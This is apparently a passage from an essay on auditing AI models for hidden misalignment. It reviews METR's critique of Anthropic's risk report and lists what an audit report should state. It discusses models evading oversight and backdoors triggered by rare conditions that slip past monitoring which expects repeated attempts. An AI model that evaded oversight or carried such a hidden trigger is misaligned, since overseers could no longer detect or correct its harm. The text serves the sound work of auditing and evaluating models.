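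The case for this depends partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading Anthropic's oversight. If that is true, the miss rate is low, and finding no severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that the models are good at evading oversight, and the possibility that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

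*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examined whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the risk was low. The reviewers' best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

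In the formula, METR accepted a low estimate for the harm but not for the miss rate. The reassurance from limited capabilities will shrink as models improve, even if every audit finds nothing.

Anthropic's argument about mitigation also seems weaker for narrow triggers. It depends on the assumption that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm many times, so that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. But a model that misbehaves only under a rare condition might make very few attempts.

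METR had no miss rate of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made small changes in response to its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

### What the auditor should report

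METR's statement about its access and independence is a good model for other audits, because readers need to know what the auditors could see and who could edit their findings. The rest of the report should let a reader work out what the search could have missed. For the purchasing office, it might contain the following:

| What to state | In the worked audit |
|---|---|
| The model tested | The exact copy the office would install, including its compression |
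| Access and independence | Weights and base model, but no training data; whether the contractor could change the report |
| Domain tested | Coding tasks in which the input identifies a public body |
| Coverage | Every triple of values for six listed attributes, with three replies per prompt; 80 simulated sessions |
| Triggers excluded | Combinations of four or more conditions, clients not on the list, triggers that develop over weeks of use |
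| Graders' error | On 200 code samples with known answers, the grader missed 12 of 100 vulnerable ones and flagged 4 of 100 safe ones |
| Leads dropped | The water authority, after 1,100 new matched pairs |
| Controls | 7 of 20 planted triggers missed, listed by kind; none of 5 harmless copies flagged |
| Probability of a hidden trigger | 10 percent before and about 6 percent after, with the assumptions behind both |

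The auditors should give the miss rate next to the main finding, where a reader in a hurry will see it. They could write that they found no sign of the assistant treating public bodies differently, and that the same audit missed 7 of 20 triggers planted to test it. They shouldn't write that the assistant has no backdoor.
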